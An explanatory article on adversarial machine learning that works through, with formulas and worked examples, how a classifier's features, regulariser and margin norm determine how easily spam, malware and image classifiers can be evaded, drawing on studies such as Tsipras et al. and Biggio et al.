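# How the Features and Objectives Chosen for a Classifier Let Attackers Force Errors

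## What does a designer choose, and what can an attacker do with it?

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail. Its designer chooses which properties of the input the program measures and which quantity training minimises, and an algorithm then learns the sorting rules from labelled examples. Adversarial machine learning studies how such programs behave when somebody profits from their errors. The field grew out of work on spam, malware and network intrusion and later spread to image recognition and language processing (Vorobeychik, 2023, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*).

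The designer's choices of features and training objective both matter to an attacker. A feature that the attacker can easily change does no harm if the classifier gives it no weight, and whether it gets weight depends on the training objective.

### A linear filter

The simplest learned spam filter adds up numbers attached to words. Its designer first chooses the features, which are the measured properties of a message that the filter uses to make its decision. Each feature usually represents one word, with a value of 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it does not. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) used a public collection of about 75,000 emails. They built a dictionary from the first 5,000 and kept the 200 terms that best separated spam from legitimate email, so nothing else in a message could affect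 their filter. To detect malicious PDF files, they used 114 features that count how often certain keywords occur in the file.

Training then gives each feature a weight. Write x for the list of feature values, w for the list of weights and b for a constant offset. The score of an input is

g(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The filter labels a message spam (+1) when its score is zero or more, and legitimate (−1) when the score is negative. Inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, which for a linear classifier is a flat surface (a hyperplane) in feature space. Linear classifiers are crude, but SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, relies on one, and they need little memory and processing time, which suits phones and embedded devices.

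A hypothetical spam filter has weights of 2 for "prize", 1 for "urgent", −1.5 for "agenda" and −1 for "minutes", and an offset of −1. A message that contains "prize" and "urgent" scores 2 and goes to the spam folder. Adding "agenda" and "minutes" lowers the score to −0.5, so the message reaches the inbox with its offer unchanged.

Training chooses the weights by minimising an objective, which usually has two parts. The loss measures how badly the scores fit the true labels, and the regulariser penalises large weights. The support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for training linear classifiers, illustrates what each part does.

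Suppose that some hyperplane puts all the spam in the training data on one side and all the legitimate mail on the other. Then infinitely many do, because a slight tilt of the hyperplane leaves every example on its proper side. Yu (2024), in *Support Vector Machines (SVM)*, a set of university lecture notes, derives the SVM as a way of choosing among them. An example xᵢ with label yᵢ lies at distance yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)/‖w‖ from the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The margin of the classifier is the smallest such distance over the training set, and the SVM takes the hyperplane whose margin is as large as possible. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the hyperplane, so one may fix the scale by letting the nearest example score exactly 1 or −1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and the largest margin belongs to the smallest weights. This gives the hard-margin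 SVM:

minimise ½‖w‖₂² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i

The subscript 2 marks ordinary Euclidean length. Real mail is rarely so tidy that a hyperplane separates it without error. The soft-margin SVM therefore replaces the strict condition with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)). A spam message that scores 2 costs nothing, one that scores 0.4 costs 0.6 although the filter catches it, and one that scores −1 costs 2. The objective becomes

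minimise ½‖w‖₂² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))

where the designer sets the constant C. A large C makes errors on the training data expensive relative to large weights.

The regulariser determines how weight spreads over the features. Suppose two words always occur together, so that only the sum of their weights affects any score, and that this sum must be 1. Putting all the weight on one word gives a penalty of ½ × 1² = 0.5. Splitting it evenly gives ½ × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.25, so the SVM splits it. Penalising the sum of absolute weights instead would make the two solutions equally good, and penalising only the largest weight would again produce the even split. The training data and the accuracy are the same in all three cases.

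### The attacker

Designers usually judge a classifier by its standard accuracy, the share of unmodified test inputs that it classifies correctly. That accuracy holds in use only if future inputs resemble the test set, and an attacker deliberately makes inputs that differ from it. We need a description of the attacker to say how different those inputs are. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented at a conference in 2013) describes the attacker by goal, knowledge and capability.

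The goal, in their setting, is to have one malicious input pass as legitimate. Strictly speaking, a score just below zero would do. But the designer could undo so slight a crossing by shifting the threshold a little, so they assume an attacker who drives the score as low as possible within a limit. For an original input x⁰ the attacker looks for an x that solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

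The distance d should reflect how much the changes burden the attacker. The limit d_max is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In spam, it might be the number of words the sender can alter before the message loses its meaning.

An attacker may know everything about a classifier or very little. With perfect knowledge, the attacker knows the features, the type of classifier and the trained weights. With limited knowledge, the attacker knows only the features and the type, but can gather similar data and train a substitute. In an experiment on PDF malware, Biggio and colleagues gave a simulated attacker 100 files to train the substitute, a fifth of the size of the original training set, and evasion succeeded only slightly less often than with perfect knowledge. The current terms, as given in a 2025 taxonomy of attacks by NIST, the US standards institute, are white-box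 for full knowledge, black-box for minimal or no knowledge and grey-box for anything in between. White-box attacks assume the attacker knows a great deal, and researchers study them mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

Capability is what the attacker can change, which depends heavily on the application. Removing an embedded object from a PDF file tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so an attacker can raise a keyword count but can hardly lower it. Some features also change together, because one addition to the file changes several counts.

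All of this describes an evasion attack: a change to an input after training, made so that the classifier errs while the true label stays the same. A poisoning attack changes the training data instead, so that the trained classifier errs. Vorobeychik's formula for poisoning shows why it is the harder problem to solve. The attacker turns the dataset D into D′ so as to

maximise U(θ(D′)) − c(D, D′), where θ(D′) minimises the training loss on D′

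U is the attacker's gain, c is the penalty for tampering, and θ(D′) is the parameters that training produces from the altered data. Evaluating each candidate change requires training the classifier again, so one optimisation is nested inside another. The objective matters here too, because the hinge loss grows without limit as an example moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, and an attacker can plant an example very far onto that side.

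*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first printed in a journal in 2014) adds a second distinction, based on the harm an attack causes. An integrity violation, such as evading a spam filter, lets malicious inputs through. An availability violation makes the system unusable for legitimate users, for instance because a corrupted filter throws away their mail. Poisoning can produce either. In a backdoor attack, the attacker controls both the training data and the input, planting a pattern during training and showing it to the classifier afterwards.

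With an attacker specified, the designer can measure robust accuracy, the accuracy that remains when the attacker may change each input within the budget. The designer can also train for it. Adversarial training replaces each training example with the worst permitted change to it:

minimise over w and b: Σᵢ max over permitted δ of loss(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

The budget is now part of the objective, so someone has to choose it, as Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*. Training with a budget of zero is ordinary training, while a budget large enough to turn any input into any other produces a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the more common class.

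### Three meanings of "less relevant"

Critics often complain that learned classifiers rely on features with little relevance to the question. "Relevance" has at least three meanings here, and each is associated with different failures.

A weakly predictive feature correlates slightly with the label and helps only when combined with many others. For example, a word might appear in 52 per cent of legitimate messages and 48 per cent of spam. A filter that adds up hundreds of such words may still be quite accurate, but an attacker who can change all of these features at once can shift the total a long way, even if each change is too small to matter alone.

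A feature may be spurious, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but need not do so in later data. If all the legitimate mail in a training set came from one company, the company's name in the footer predicts legitimacy very well. A filter that relies on the name will make errors when installed elsewhere, even without an attacker. An attacker who notices this dependence can cause such errors deliberately.

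A feature may also be irrelevant to what makes the true label true. A PDF file is malicious because of the code it carries. Yet Biggio and colleagues found that their simulated attacks on a linear classifier in most cases first changed the keyword /Linearized, which marks files laid out for quick viewing over the web. The classifier had learned a large weight for this keyword because it occurs mainly in legitimate files. The keyword has nothing to do with whether a file does damage, so an attacker can add it without making the file less harmful. If the classifier had relied on the malicious code itself, the attacker would have had to make the file less harmful to evade detection.

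In the last example, /Linearized was irrelevant but strongly predictive, so a correlation test would have ranked it near the top. A designer who throws out every weakly predictive feature therefore keeps irrelevant features like this one, and may cause the classifier to put more weight on them.

The term "non-robust feature" applies to all three. Such a feature predicts the label on ordinary data, but a change within the attacker's budget can make it predict the wrong label. Whether a feature is robust depends on the attacker as well as the data. For example, a word count that is non-robust against a spammer who can add ten words may be robust if the spammer can add none.

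### The cheapest evasion

For a linear classifier it is possible to say exactly how large a change the attacker needs. The answer depends on how one measures size, and a norm is a rule for doing that. For a change δ, a list with one entry per feature, the common choices are these:

- The 1-norm adds up the absolute values of the entries, so it measures the total change.
- The 2-norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares.
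- The ∞-norm is the largest absolute entry, so it measures the most that any single feature moves.

All three are p-norms, ‖δ‖_p = (Σᵢ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), with the ∞-norm as the limit for large p. An attacker with a 1-norm budget does best by changing a few features by a lot, which makes the attack sparse. An ∞-norm budget limits only the largest change, so the attacker may change every feature a little, which makes the attack dense. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) also uses "dense" for the ∞-norm, but Demontis and colleagues use it for attacks with a 2-norm budget.

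Now let an input have score g(x) = w·x + b. Adding δ changes the score by w·δ, so to reach the boundary the attacker needs w·δ = −g(x). Hölder's inequality limits what a change of given size can achieve:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. The 2-norm is its own dual, and the 1-norm and the ∞-norm are dual to each other. Putting the two statements together gives |g(x)| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p, and hence

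‖δ‖_p ≥ |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q

No smaller change can reach the boundary, but a change of exactly this size can. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) restates a lemma by Melachrinoudis that gives the optimal change, in which feature i moves against the sign of its weight, in proportion to |wᵢ|^(q−1). With p = 2 the exponent is 1, and each feature moves in proportion to its weight. With p = ∞ the exponent is 0, and every feature with a non-zero weight moves by the same amount. As p approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit, and the whole change concentrates on the feature with the largest weight. The right-hand side is therefore the p-norm distance from the input to the boundary, and moving any further in the same direction flips the decision. Mangasarian's *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (1997) had already used a closed form of this kind in a method for fitting classifiers.

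Franceschi and colleagues prove the formula in a more pictorial way. Put a small ball around the input and let it grow until it touches the boundary. In the ∞-norm the "ball" is a cube, and a growing cube meets a flat surface at a corner, where every coordinate has moved by the full amount. In the 1-norm it is a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, so first contact comes at a point where only one coordinate has moved. (If several weights tie, the cube or diamond may touch along an edge or face as well, but a corner still does the job.)

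Because the weights do not depend on the input, the most effective feature to change is the same for every message or file. In the PDF experiment, the simulated attack kept raising the same highest-weighted keyword count until it reached its upper limit, then moved to the next. Five to ten changes were almost always enough to evade the linear SVM, regardless of the setting of C.

### One margin, two classifiers

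Two hypothetical classifiers take the same 100 features as input. Classifier A puts a weight of 1 on one feature and zero on the others, while Classifier B puts a weight of 0.1 on all 100. Some input scores 0.5 under both.

The weight vectors of A and B both have Euclidean length 1 (for B, √(100 × 0.01) = 1). So the input lies at Euclidean distance 0.5 from each boundary, and if it is the nearest training example, both classifiers have a margin of 0.5. The SVM's regulariser, ½‖w‖₂², is also 0.5 for both, so it does not distinguish between them.

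In the other norms they are far apart. A's weight vector has length 1 in every norm. B's has a 1-norm of 100 × 0.1 = 10 and an ∞-norm of 0.1. Dividing 0.5 by the dual norm in each case gives:

| Size of change that reaches the boundary | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attack (1-norm, total change) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Euclidean attack (2-norm) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Dense attack (∞-norm, change per feature) | 0.5 | 0.05 |

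A sparse attacker needs ten times as much budget to change B's classification as to change A's, while a dense attacker needs only a tenth as much. For example, if a dense attacker can change every feature by 0.1, A's score falls from 0.5 to 0.4 and its classification doesn't change, but B's score falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, from 0.5 to −0.5. If a sparse attacker can change a single feature by 1, A's score falls to −0.5 and B's falls only to 0.4.

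Ordinary testing would not reveal B's weakness. If each of B's features moves up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.05, a tenth of the shift needed to change the decision. An attacker chooses movements that all push the score in the same direction, so their effects add up to the full 0.5. Franceschi and colleagues prove more generally that, under an ∞-norm limit, random noise has to be larger than the worst-case change by a factor of about ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ to change the decision, up to constants that depend on how often the noise is required to succeed. That factor is 10 for B and 1 for A. A classifier that spreads its weight across many features can therefore look very stable under random noise and still make an error after a small change in the right direction.

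So a margin gives its full guarantee only against an attacker whose changes are measured in the same norm. Faghri and colleagues state a lemma from the literature on robust optimisation: on separable data, the linear classifier with the largest margin in a given norm also withstands the largest attack in that norm. Against an attacker who uses a different norm, the margin guarantees only what the inequalities between the norms imply. A Euclidean margin of m guarantees a distance of at least m against sparse attacks, and A gets exactly that minimum. Against dense attacks on d features, it guarantees only m/√d, and B also gets exactly the minimum, since 0.5/√100 = 0.05. This guarantee shrinks as the number of features grows, and for the 784-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits that researchers often use, it is m/28.

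Demontis and colleagues draw on a theorem by Xu and colleagues for data that no hyperplane separates. The theorem states that, under mild conditions, minimising the hinge loss under the worst bounded changes to the training examples is equivalent to minimising the ordinary hinge loss plus a penalty on the weights, measured in the norm dual to the attacker's. A designer who uses ½‖w‖₂² by default has therefore in effect assumed a Euclidean attacker. A sparse attacker calls for a penalty on the largest absolute weight, and a dense attacker calls for a penalty on the sum of absolute weights.

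A designer who leaves out the regulariser still makes this choice by picking a training algorithm. Training algorithms have an implicit bias, a tendency to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data. Faghri and colleagues show that, for linear models on separable data, if plain gradient descent runs long enough on the exponential loss (a smooth relative of the hinge loss), the weights converge to the direction of the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, leads to the classifier most robust against ∞-norm attacks. Sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step, leads to the one most robust against 1-norm attacks.

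None of these norms necessarily describes a real attacker well. Vorobeychik observes that security researchers have mostly used the 1-norm or 2-norm and vision researchers the 2-norm or ∞-norm, and he attributes the difference largely to research conventions. In spam filtering, when each feature is the presence or absence of a word, an attacker cannot change a feature by 0.05, so the dense attack on B is impossible. The sparse attack is still possible, but it must remove whole words. Removing five brings B's score to exactly zero, and removing a sixth makes it negative. The direction of change also matters. Every weight in A and B is positive, so an attacker who can add words but not remove them cannot lower either score, however large the budget.

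## How can many weak features defeat an accurate maximum-margin classifier?

Classifier B's weights, spread over 100 features, were invented to make it weak against a dense attacker. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which training produces such weights, and the resulting fragile classifier is very nearly the most accurate one possible.

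### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

In this task the true label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, is a strong predictor that equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak predictors, each drawn independently from N(ηy, 1), the normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small positive number.

With d = 10,000, η = 0.04 and p = 0.95, a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95 per cent of the time, while one that uses only the sign of a single weak feature is right 51.6 per cent. But the noise in the weak features is independent, so averaging them cancels most of it. The average has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Its mean is therefore four standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is wrong only about 3 times in 100,000.

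Suppose a dense attacker can shift every feature by 0.08. Subtracting 0.08y from each weak feature changes its mean from 0.04y to −0.04y. The average of the weak features is then centered four of its standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, so its sign is right only about 3 times in 100,000, although each weak feature has moved by less than a tenth of its own standard deviation. The strong feature is 1 or −1 and would have to move by 1 to reach zero, so this attacker cannot reverse it.

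The accuracy of the average depends heavily on the budget:

| Budget per feature | Average of the weak features | Strong feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.997% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.08 | 0.003% | 95% |

Against an attacker with a budget of 0.02, the weak features are still a better choice than the strong feature, but by a budget of 0.04 they are useless.

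The attacker does not need to know the trained weights. Any accurate classifier trained on data from this distribution will rely on the weak features in the same direction, so pushing each of them against the label works on all such classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues suggest this might help explain transferability, the common finding that an input altered to fool one model often fools others too.

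### The cap on robust accuracy

Perhaps a cleverer classifier could use the weak features on ordinary inputs and still resist the attack. The first theorem of Tsipras and colleagues limits how far this can go. If a classifier has standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ, and the attacker may shift each feature by 2η or more, then

robust accuracy ≤ δp/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the cap on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99 per cent standard accuracy can have at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and one with 96 per cent can have at most 76 per cent. At 95 per cent standard accuracy the cap is also 95 per cent, which a classifier using only the strong feature achieves.

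The proof considers the 5 per cent of unmodified inputs in which x₁ is wrong and therefore conflicts with the weak features. A classifier with 99 per cent accuracy can err on at most a fifth of these inputs, because a fifth of 5 per cent is 1 per cent of all inputs. It must therefore agree with the weak features in at least 80 per cent of the conflicts.

The attack turns the 95 per cent of inputs with a correct x₁ into conflicts as well, except that now the weak features are wrong. These inputs have exactly the same distribution as natural conflicts from the other class, so the classifier has no way to treat them differently. It sides with the weak features at least 80 per cent of the time and gets at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19 per cent of all inputs right. (It could spend some of its allowed errors on inputs without a conflict, but that would gain it less.)

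This argument doesn't depend on the classifier being linear or on the amount of training data, so a neural network trained on unlimited examples would be subject to the same cap.

### What the SVM's objective rewards

The first theorem does not establish whether training would produce the accurate classifier or the robust one. The second theorem does so for the soft-margin SVM. (The hard-margin version does not apply because normal distributions have unbounded tails, so no hyperplane separates the two classes completely.) Suppose η is at least 4/√d, p is at most 0.975, and the SVM minimises its expected loss over the whole distribution, with the regulariser set so that the weight vector has Euclidean length 1. Its standard accuracy then exceeds 99 per cent, but its robust accuracy falls below 1 per cent once the attacker can shift each feature by 2η. The example above just meets these conditions,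 since 4/√10,000 = 0.04.

The weak features together give a much lower hinge loss than x₁ for the same penalty, ½‖w‖₂² = 0.5. They all have the same distribution, so the regulariser splits weight evenly among them, as it did with the two words that always occur together. If they receive all the weight, each gets 0.01, and the score has mean 4y and standard deviation 1. The product of y and the score is rarely below 1, so the expected hinge loss is less than 0.0004. If x₁ receives all the weight, the score is 1 or −1. It has the wrong sign 5 per cent of the time, and each error has a hinge loss of 2, so the expected loss is 0.1, at least 250 times as much. The proof shows that the best mixture still gives the weak features so much weight that x₁ almost never changes the decision.

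A typical input lies at Euclidean distance 4 from the boundary of the weak-feature classifier and 1 from the boundary of the strong-feature classifier. The weak features are therefore much safer by the measure the SVM uses. But in the ∞-norm, which matters for a dense attacker, the distances are 0.04 and 1, respectively.

Adversarial training changes the loss. By Hölder's inequality, a dense attacker with budget ε can lower the score on the correct side by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case hinge loss is

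max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁)

A weak feature with positive weight wᵢ adds wᵢη on average to the score for the correct class and wᵢε to the attacker's term, so it changes the quantity inside the loss by an average of wᵢ(ε − η). With ε = 0.08 and η = 0.04, each unit of weight adds 0.04 to the average score but lets the attacker subtract 0.08. The feature's noise raises the loss further, because the hinge loss penalises low scores but stops falling once the score exceeds 1. Setting the weight to zero therefore lowers both the loss and the regulariser. The strong feature's average agreement with the label is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so each unit of its weight adds 0.90 to the average score and lets the attacker subtract 0.08.

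Training on the adversarial loss therefore removes every weak feature and leaves only x₁. The resulting SVM's standard accuracy and its robust accuracy against any budget below 1 are both p, or 95 per cent here. Putting weight on a feature whose average agreement with the label is below the attacker's budget ε increases the adversarial loss.

The ordinary regulariser penalises reliance on the weak features and reliance on x₁ equally, as it did classifiers A and B. But the weak-feature solution has a 1-norm of 100, while the solution using x₁ has a 1-norm of 1. At ε = 0.08, the attacker's term is therefore 8 for the weak features, which exceeds their typical score of 4, but only 0.08 for x₁.

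### A check on handwritten digits

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens, using a logistic loss rather than the hinge loss. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change every pixel by 0.2, which is a large change.

The standard classifier was right on 92 per cent of unmodified test images and 15 per cent of attacked ones. Adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked images to about 75 per cent and cut the 1-norm of the weights from 41 to 14. The paper also reports that the adversarially trained classifier was right on only 70 per cent of unmodified test images. These two test accuracies are inconsistent, because an attacker may leave an image unchanged, so accuracy on attacked images cannot exceed accuracy on unmodified ones. The training accuracies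 are consistent, at 94 per cent on unmodified images and 76 per cent on attacked ones, compared with 98 and 14 per cent for the standard classifier.

The weights matched the theory's predictions. Standard training gave weight even to pixels that had almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Some of the weak correlations may be due to chance, because in a finite training set even a pixel unrelated to the label will correlate with it slightly. Standard training will use these chance correlations too.

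They then tried a much simpler repair. They kept only the pixels most correlated with the label and trained in the ordinary way. With few pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added less correlated pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates in at least one real dataset, but the task was easy, with only two classes, and the model was linear. The experiment doesn't establish whether the accuracy trade-off holds for harder data.

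### Minimum margin and average margin

An SVM's margin depends only on the nearest training example. Wu and Yu (2019) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* that this makes SVMs more fragile. They claim that training tends to increase the minimum margin, which the SVM maximises, at the expense of the average margin, the mean distance from the examples to the boundary.

In a small invented dataset, 99 of every 100 positive examples lie at the point (4, 0) and one lies at (0, 3). The negative examples are their mirror images through the origin. A classifier with weights (0.8, 0.6) puts the common examples at distance 3.2 from the boundary and the rare ones at 1.8. The maximum-margin classifier has weights (0.6, 0.8) and puts all of them at 2.4. It raises the minimum distance from 1.8 to 2.4 by moving the boundary closer to 99 per cent of the data, which lowers the average distance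 from about 3.19 to 2.4.

Wu and Yu tested the idea on MNIST zeros and ones, which a hyperplane can separate. They trained a logistic regression with gradient descent, which is implicitly biased towards the hard-margin SVM. Because the model is linear, each image's margin, its distance from the decision boundary, is exact. The minimum margin rose steadily towards the SVM's value, but the average margin fell sharply in the first few passes through the data and kept falling even after the classifier stopped making training errors. The average margin also fell on test images while test error did not rise, so overfitting does not explain the fall.

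The same pattern appeared in three models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The distances to these models' boundaries were estimates, however, because no practical method computes the exact distance for a neural network.

The proposed repair adds a reward for average margin to the training objective. For neural networks, it also adds a penalty that discourages the layers from stretching distances. For a simple network on MNIST, the two together raised accuracy under attacks of Euclidean size 1 from 49 to 81 per cent and lowered standard accuracy from 98 to 96 per cent. However, the stretching penalty alone also reached 81 per cent, so most of that gain did not come from the average-margin reward. The reward made more difference for a convolutional network, where accuracy under attacks of size 2 was 97 per cent. That figure is hard to reconcile with an estimated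 average margin of 1.4. Either the estimate was much too low or the attack missed changes that would have caused errors.

Wu and Yu note that minimum and average margin do not conflict on some symmetric datasets, and they leave a theoretical explanation to future work. Average margin, like minimum margin, depends on the norm. In the Tsipras model, a designer who maximised average Euclidean margin would choose the weak-feature classifier, which a dense attacker defeats.

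### Attacks that leave the true label alone

An attack in the Tsipras model alters a great deal of evidence. Using the numbers above, one can work out the log-odds of the label given the features, which is the score of the best possible classifier:

2η(x₂ + … + x_{d+1}) + x₁ ln(p/(1 − p)) = 0.08(x₂ + … + x_{d+1}) + 2.94x₁

For a typical positive example, the weak features contribute about +32 before the attack and about −32 after it. The label remains positive only because it was assigned before the attack. Anyone who saw only the altered features and did not know about the attack would be right to conclude that the example was negative.

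Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study whether linear classifiers also fail when the attacker is not allowed to change the evidence that determines the label. They suppose that a true weight vector w* determines the label, or its probability, through the score w*·x, and that training has produced a different vector w. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's decision without changing the true score. The shift in the Tsipras model is not consistent by this definition.

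To keep the true score fixed, the change must be at right angles to w*. It can then make use only of w⊥, the part of the learned weights that is itself at right angles to w*. With no offset, a consistent attack of Euclidean size ε exists exactly when

ε ≥ |w·x| / ‖w⊥‖₂

This is the distance formula for linear classifiers with ‖w⊥‖₂ in place of ‖w‖₂. If w points in the same direction as w*, then w⊥ is zero and no consistent attack exists. But w has to be very closely aligned with w* before consistent attacks need to be much larger than unrestricted ones. When the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 0.5, a consistent attack needs to be only 15 per cent larger. At 0.9 it needs to be 2.3 times as large, and at 0.99 about 7 times.

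High dimension makes the attacker's job easier. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed and scaled so that their typical length is 1 whatever the number of features. The part of an input that lies along any one direction, including the direction of w, is then only about 1/√d. Most inputs are therefore close to the boundary compared with their own length. For a cosine of 0.5 and attacks a tenth as long as the input, the formula of Vilucchio and colleagues gives these probabilities that a consistent attack exists:

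| Number of features | Probability of a consistent attack |
|---|---|
| 10 | 22% |
| 100 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% |

For a classifier with d features trained in the ordinary way on d examples, the calculated error rate under consistent attacks of size about 1/√d is 50 per cent. With 10,000 features, an attack of this size is 1 per cent of the input's length.

In this model, an accurate and robust classifier exists, with weights parallel to w*, and the vulnerability comes from not having found it. More training data therefore helps, unlike in the Tsipras model, where no such classifier existed. The extra data reduces errors from consistent attacks faster than errors from unrestricted ones. However, under the paper's assumptions about the true weights, no estimation method gets their direction exactly right from finite data, so some vulnerability always remains.

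These results assume normally distributed inputs and let the numbers of features and examples grow together. They also require attacks to keep the true score exactly fixed, although many changes shift the score slightly without altering the label. The calculated error rates are therefore lower bounds on the error rates that label-preserving attacks can cause.

### More pixels

In both theories, smaller changes become dangerous as the number of features grows. In the Tsipras model, the combined accuracy of the weak features stays constant as their number d grows if η = 4/√d. The attacker then needs to shift each feature by 8/√d, which is 0.8 for 100 features and 0.008 for a million.

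Photographs allow a rough test, because the number of pixels can change while the subject stays the same. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, reduced three sets of high-resolution images to four sizes, from 64×64 to 400×400 pixels. One set showed vegetable seeds, another (Food-30) showed dishes of food, and the third (ResynthDB) contained pictures to be classified by which of ten image generators had produced them. They trained 192 networks, each on images of a single size, using four architectures, with or without various defences. For each network, they estimated the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to make it misclassify 90 per cent of the images it had classified correctly.

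That change was smaller for larger images. For the most robust network at each size, it fell nearly sixfold on Food-30 and 23-fold on ResynthDB. On the usual 0–255 pixel scale, the typical change per pixel fell from 4.5 to 1.9 for the food pictures and from 2.2 to 0.4 for the generated ones.

These results fall between two simple predictions. Images at 400×400 have 39 times as many pixels as images at 64×64. If enlarging an image only spread the same information over more pixels, the attacker could enlarge the attack with it, and the required change per pixel would stay the same. If the extra pixels acted like extra weak features in the Tsipras model, the required mean squared change would fall 39-fold.

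The total Euclidean size of the required attack, however, rose with image size, from about 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30 and from 0.9 to 1.2 on ResynthDB, because larger images have more pixels to change. It didn't rise for every network. For an undefended ResNet-50, a common image classifier, the total on ResynthDB fell from 0.29 to 0.16. So larger images were easier to attack with changes too small to notice, but not by every measure.

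The reason remains unclear. Several theorems show that small attacks become unavoidable in high dimension if each class of inputs is spread widely enough over the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that the volume each class occupies shrinks at least exponentially as pixels are added, so those theorems do not settle the matter. The researchers leave open whether the data or the networks are the cause, but they suggest that the effect may be larger where a task depends on weak cues, as identifying an image generator probably does. This fits the weak-feature account, but the experiment did not test it directly.

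### How much depends on the assumptions?

The Tsipras model assumes that no feature is both reliable under attack and sufficient for high accuracy. The strong feature remains useful under attack, but it is wrong 5 per cent of the time, and a classifier can do better only by using features that the attacker controls. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions in effect rule out a classifier that is both robust and very accurate.

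The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. For a classifier with 99 per cent standard accuracy, the cap on robust accuracy is 9 per cent if p = 0.90, 19 per cent if p = 0.95 and 39 per cent if p = 0.975. If p = 0.99, the cap is 99 per cent, so that level of standard accuracy no longer conflicts with robustness. In general, relying on the strong feature alone lowers standard accuracy by at most 1 − p, so the theorem matters mainly when the best robust feature is mediocre.

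People seem to be a counterexample for images, since they recognise objects accurately and are not fooled by small changes to pixels. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. They add that a model may rely on such features even where a perfect robust classifier exists. The second point matters more to a designer, but their theorems do not establish it. The SVM result requires p to be at most 0.975, so it does not explain why training can fail when a sufficient feature is available.

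The independence of the weak features matters just as much. Averaging 10,000 of them works well because their noise cancels. If the noise in every pair of weak features had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.1 instead of 0.01, and the average would have the right sign only about 65 per cent of the time. The SVM would then probably rely on x₁, and the vulnerability would largely disappear. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so a picture with 10,000 pixels contains far fewer than 10,000 independent features. The danger depends on how many independent weak features the data contain and whether one attacker can shift them all at once.

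## Why use a misleading feature when a reliable one would do?

In the Tsipras model, the strong feature was wrong 5 per cent of the time, so a classifier could not be very accurate without the weak ones. Many real tasks, however, have a feature that determines the label. An animal's shape, for example, determines whether it is a cow or a camel. Yet classifiers trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand also use the background, and they make errors when a cow stands on sand. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) ask why classifiers use such unreliable features, starting with a case in which they use only the reliable one.

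### Four points

Each example in this case has two features. The reliable feature x₁ always equals the label y. The spurious feature x₂ equals y in most of the training data, say 90 per cent, and −y in the rest. Every example therefore lies at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−1, −1).

The hard-margin SVM must satisfy w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1 for examples in which the two features agree and w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1 for those in which they conflict. (The offset is zero by symmetry.) Together these conditions require w₁ ≥ 1 + |w₂|, so any weight on x₂ forces more weight onto x₁. The smallest weights that satisfy them are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the classifier ignores the spurious feature. This holds even if only one training example in a million shows a conflict, because the conditions depend on where the examples lie, not on their number.

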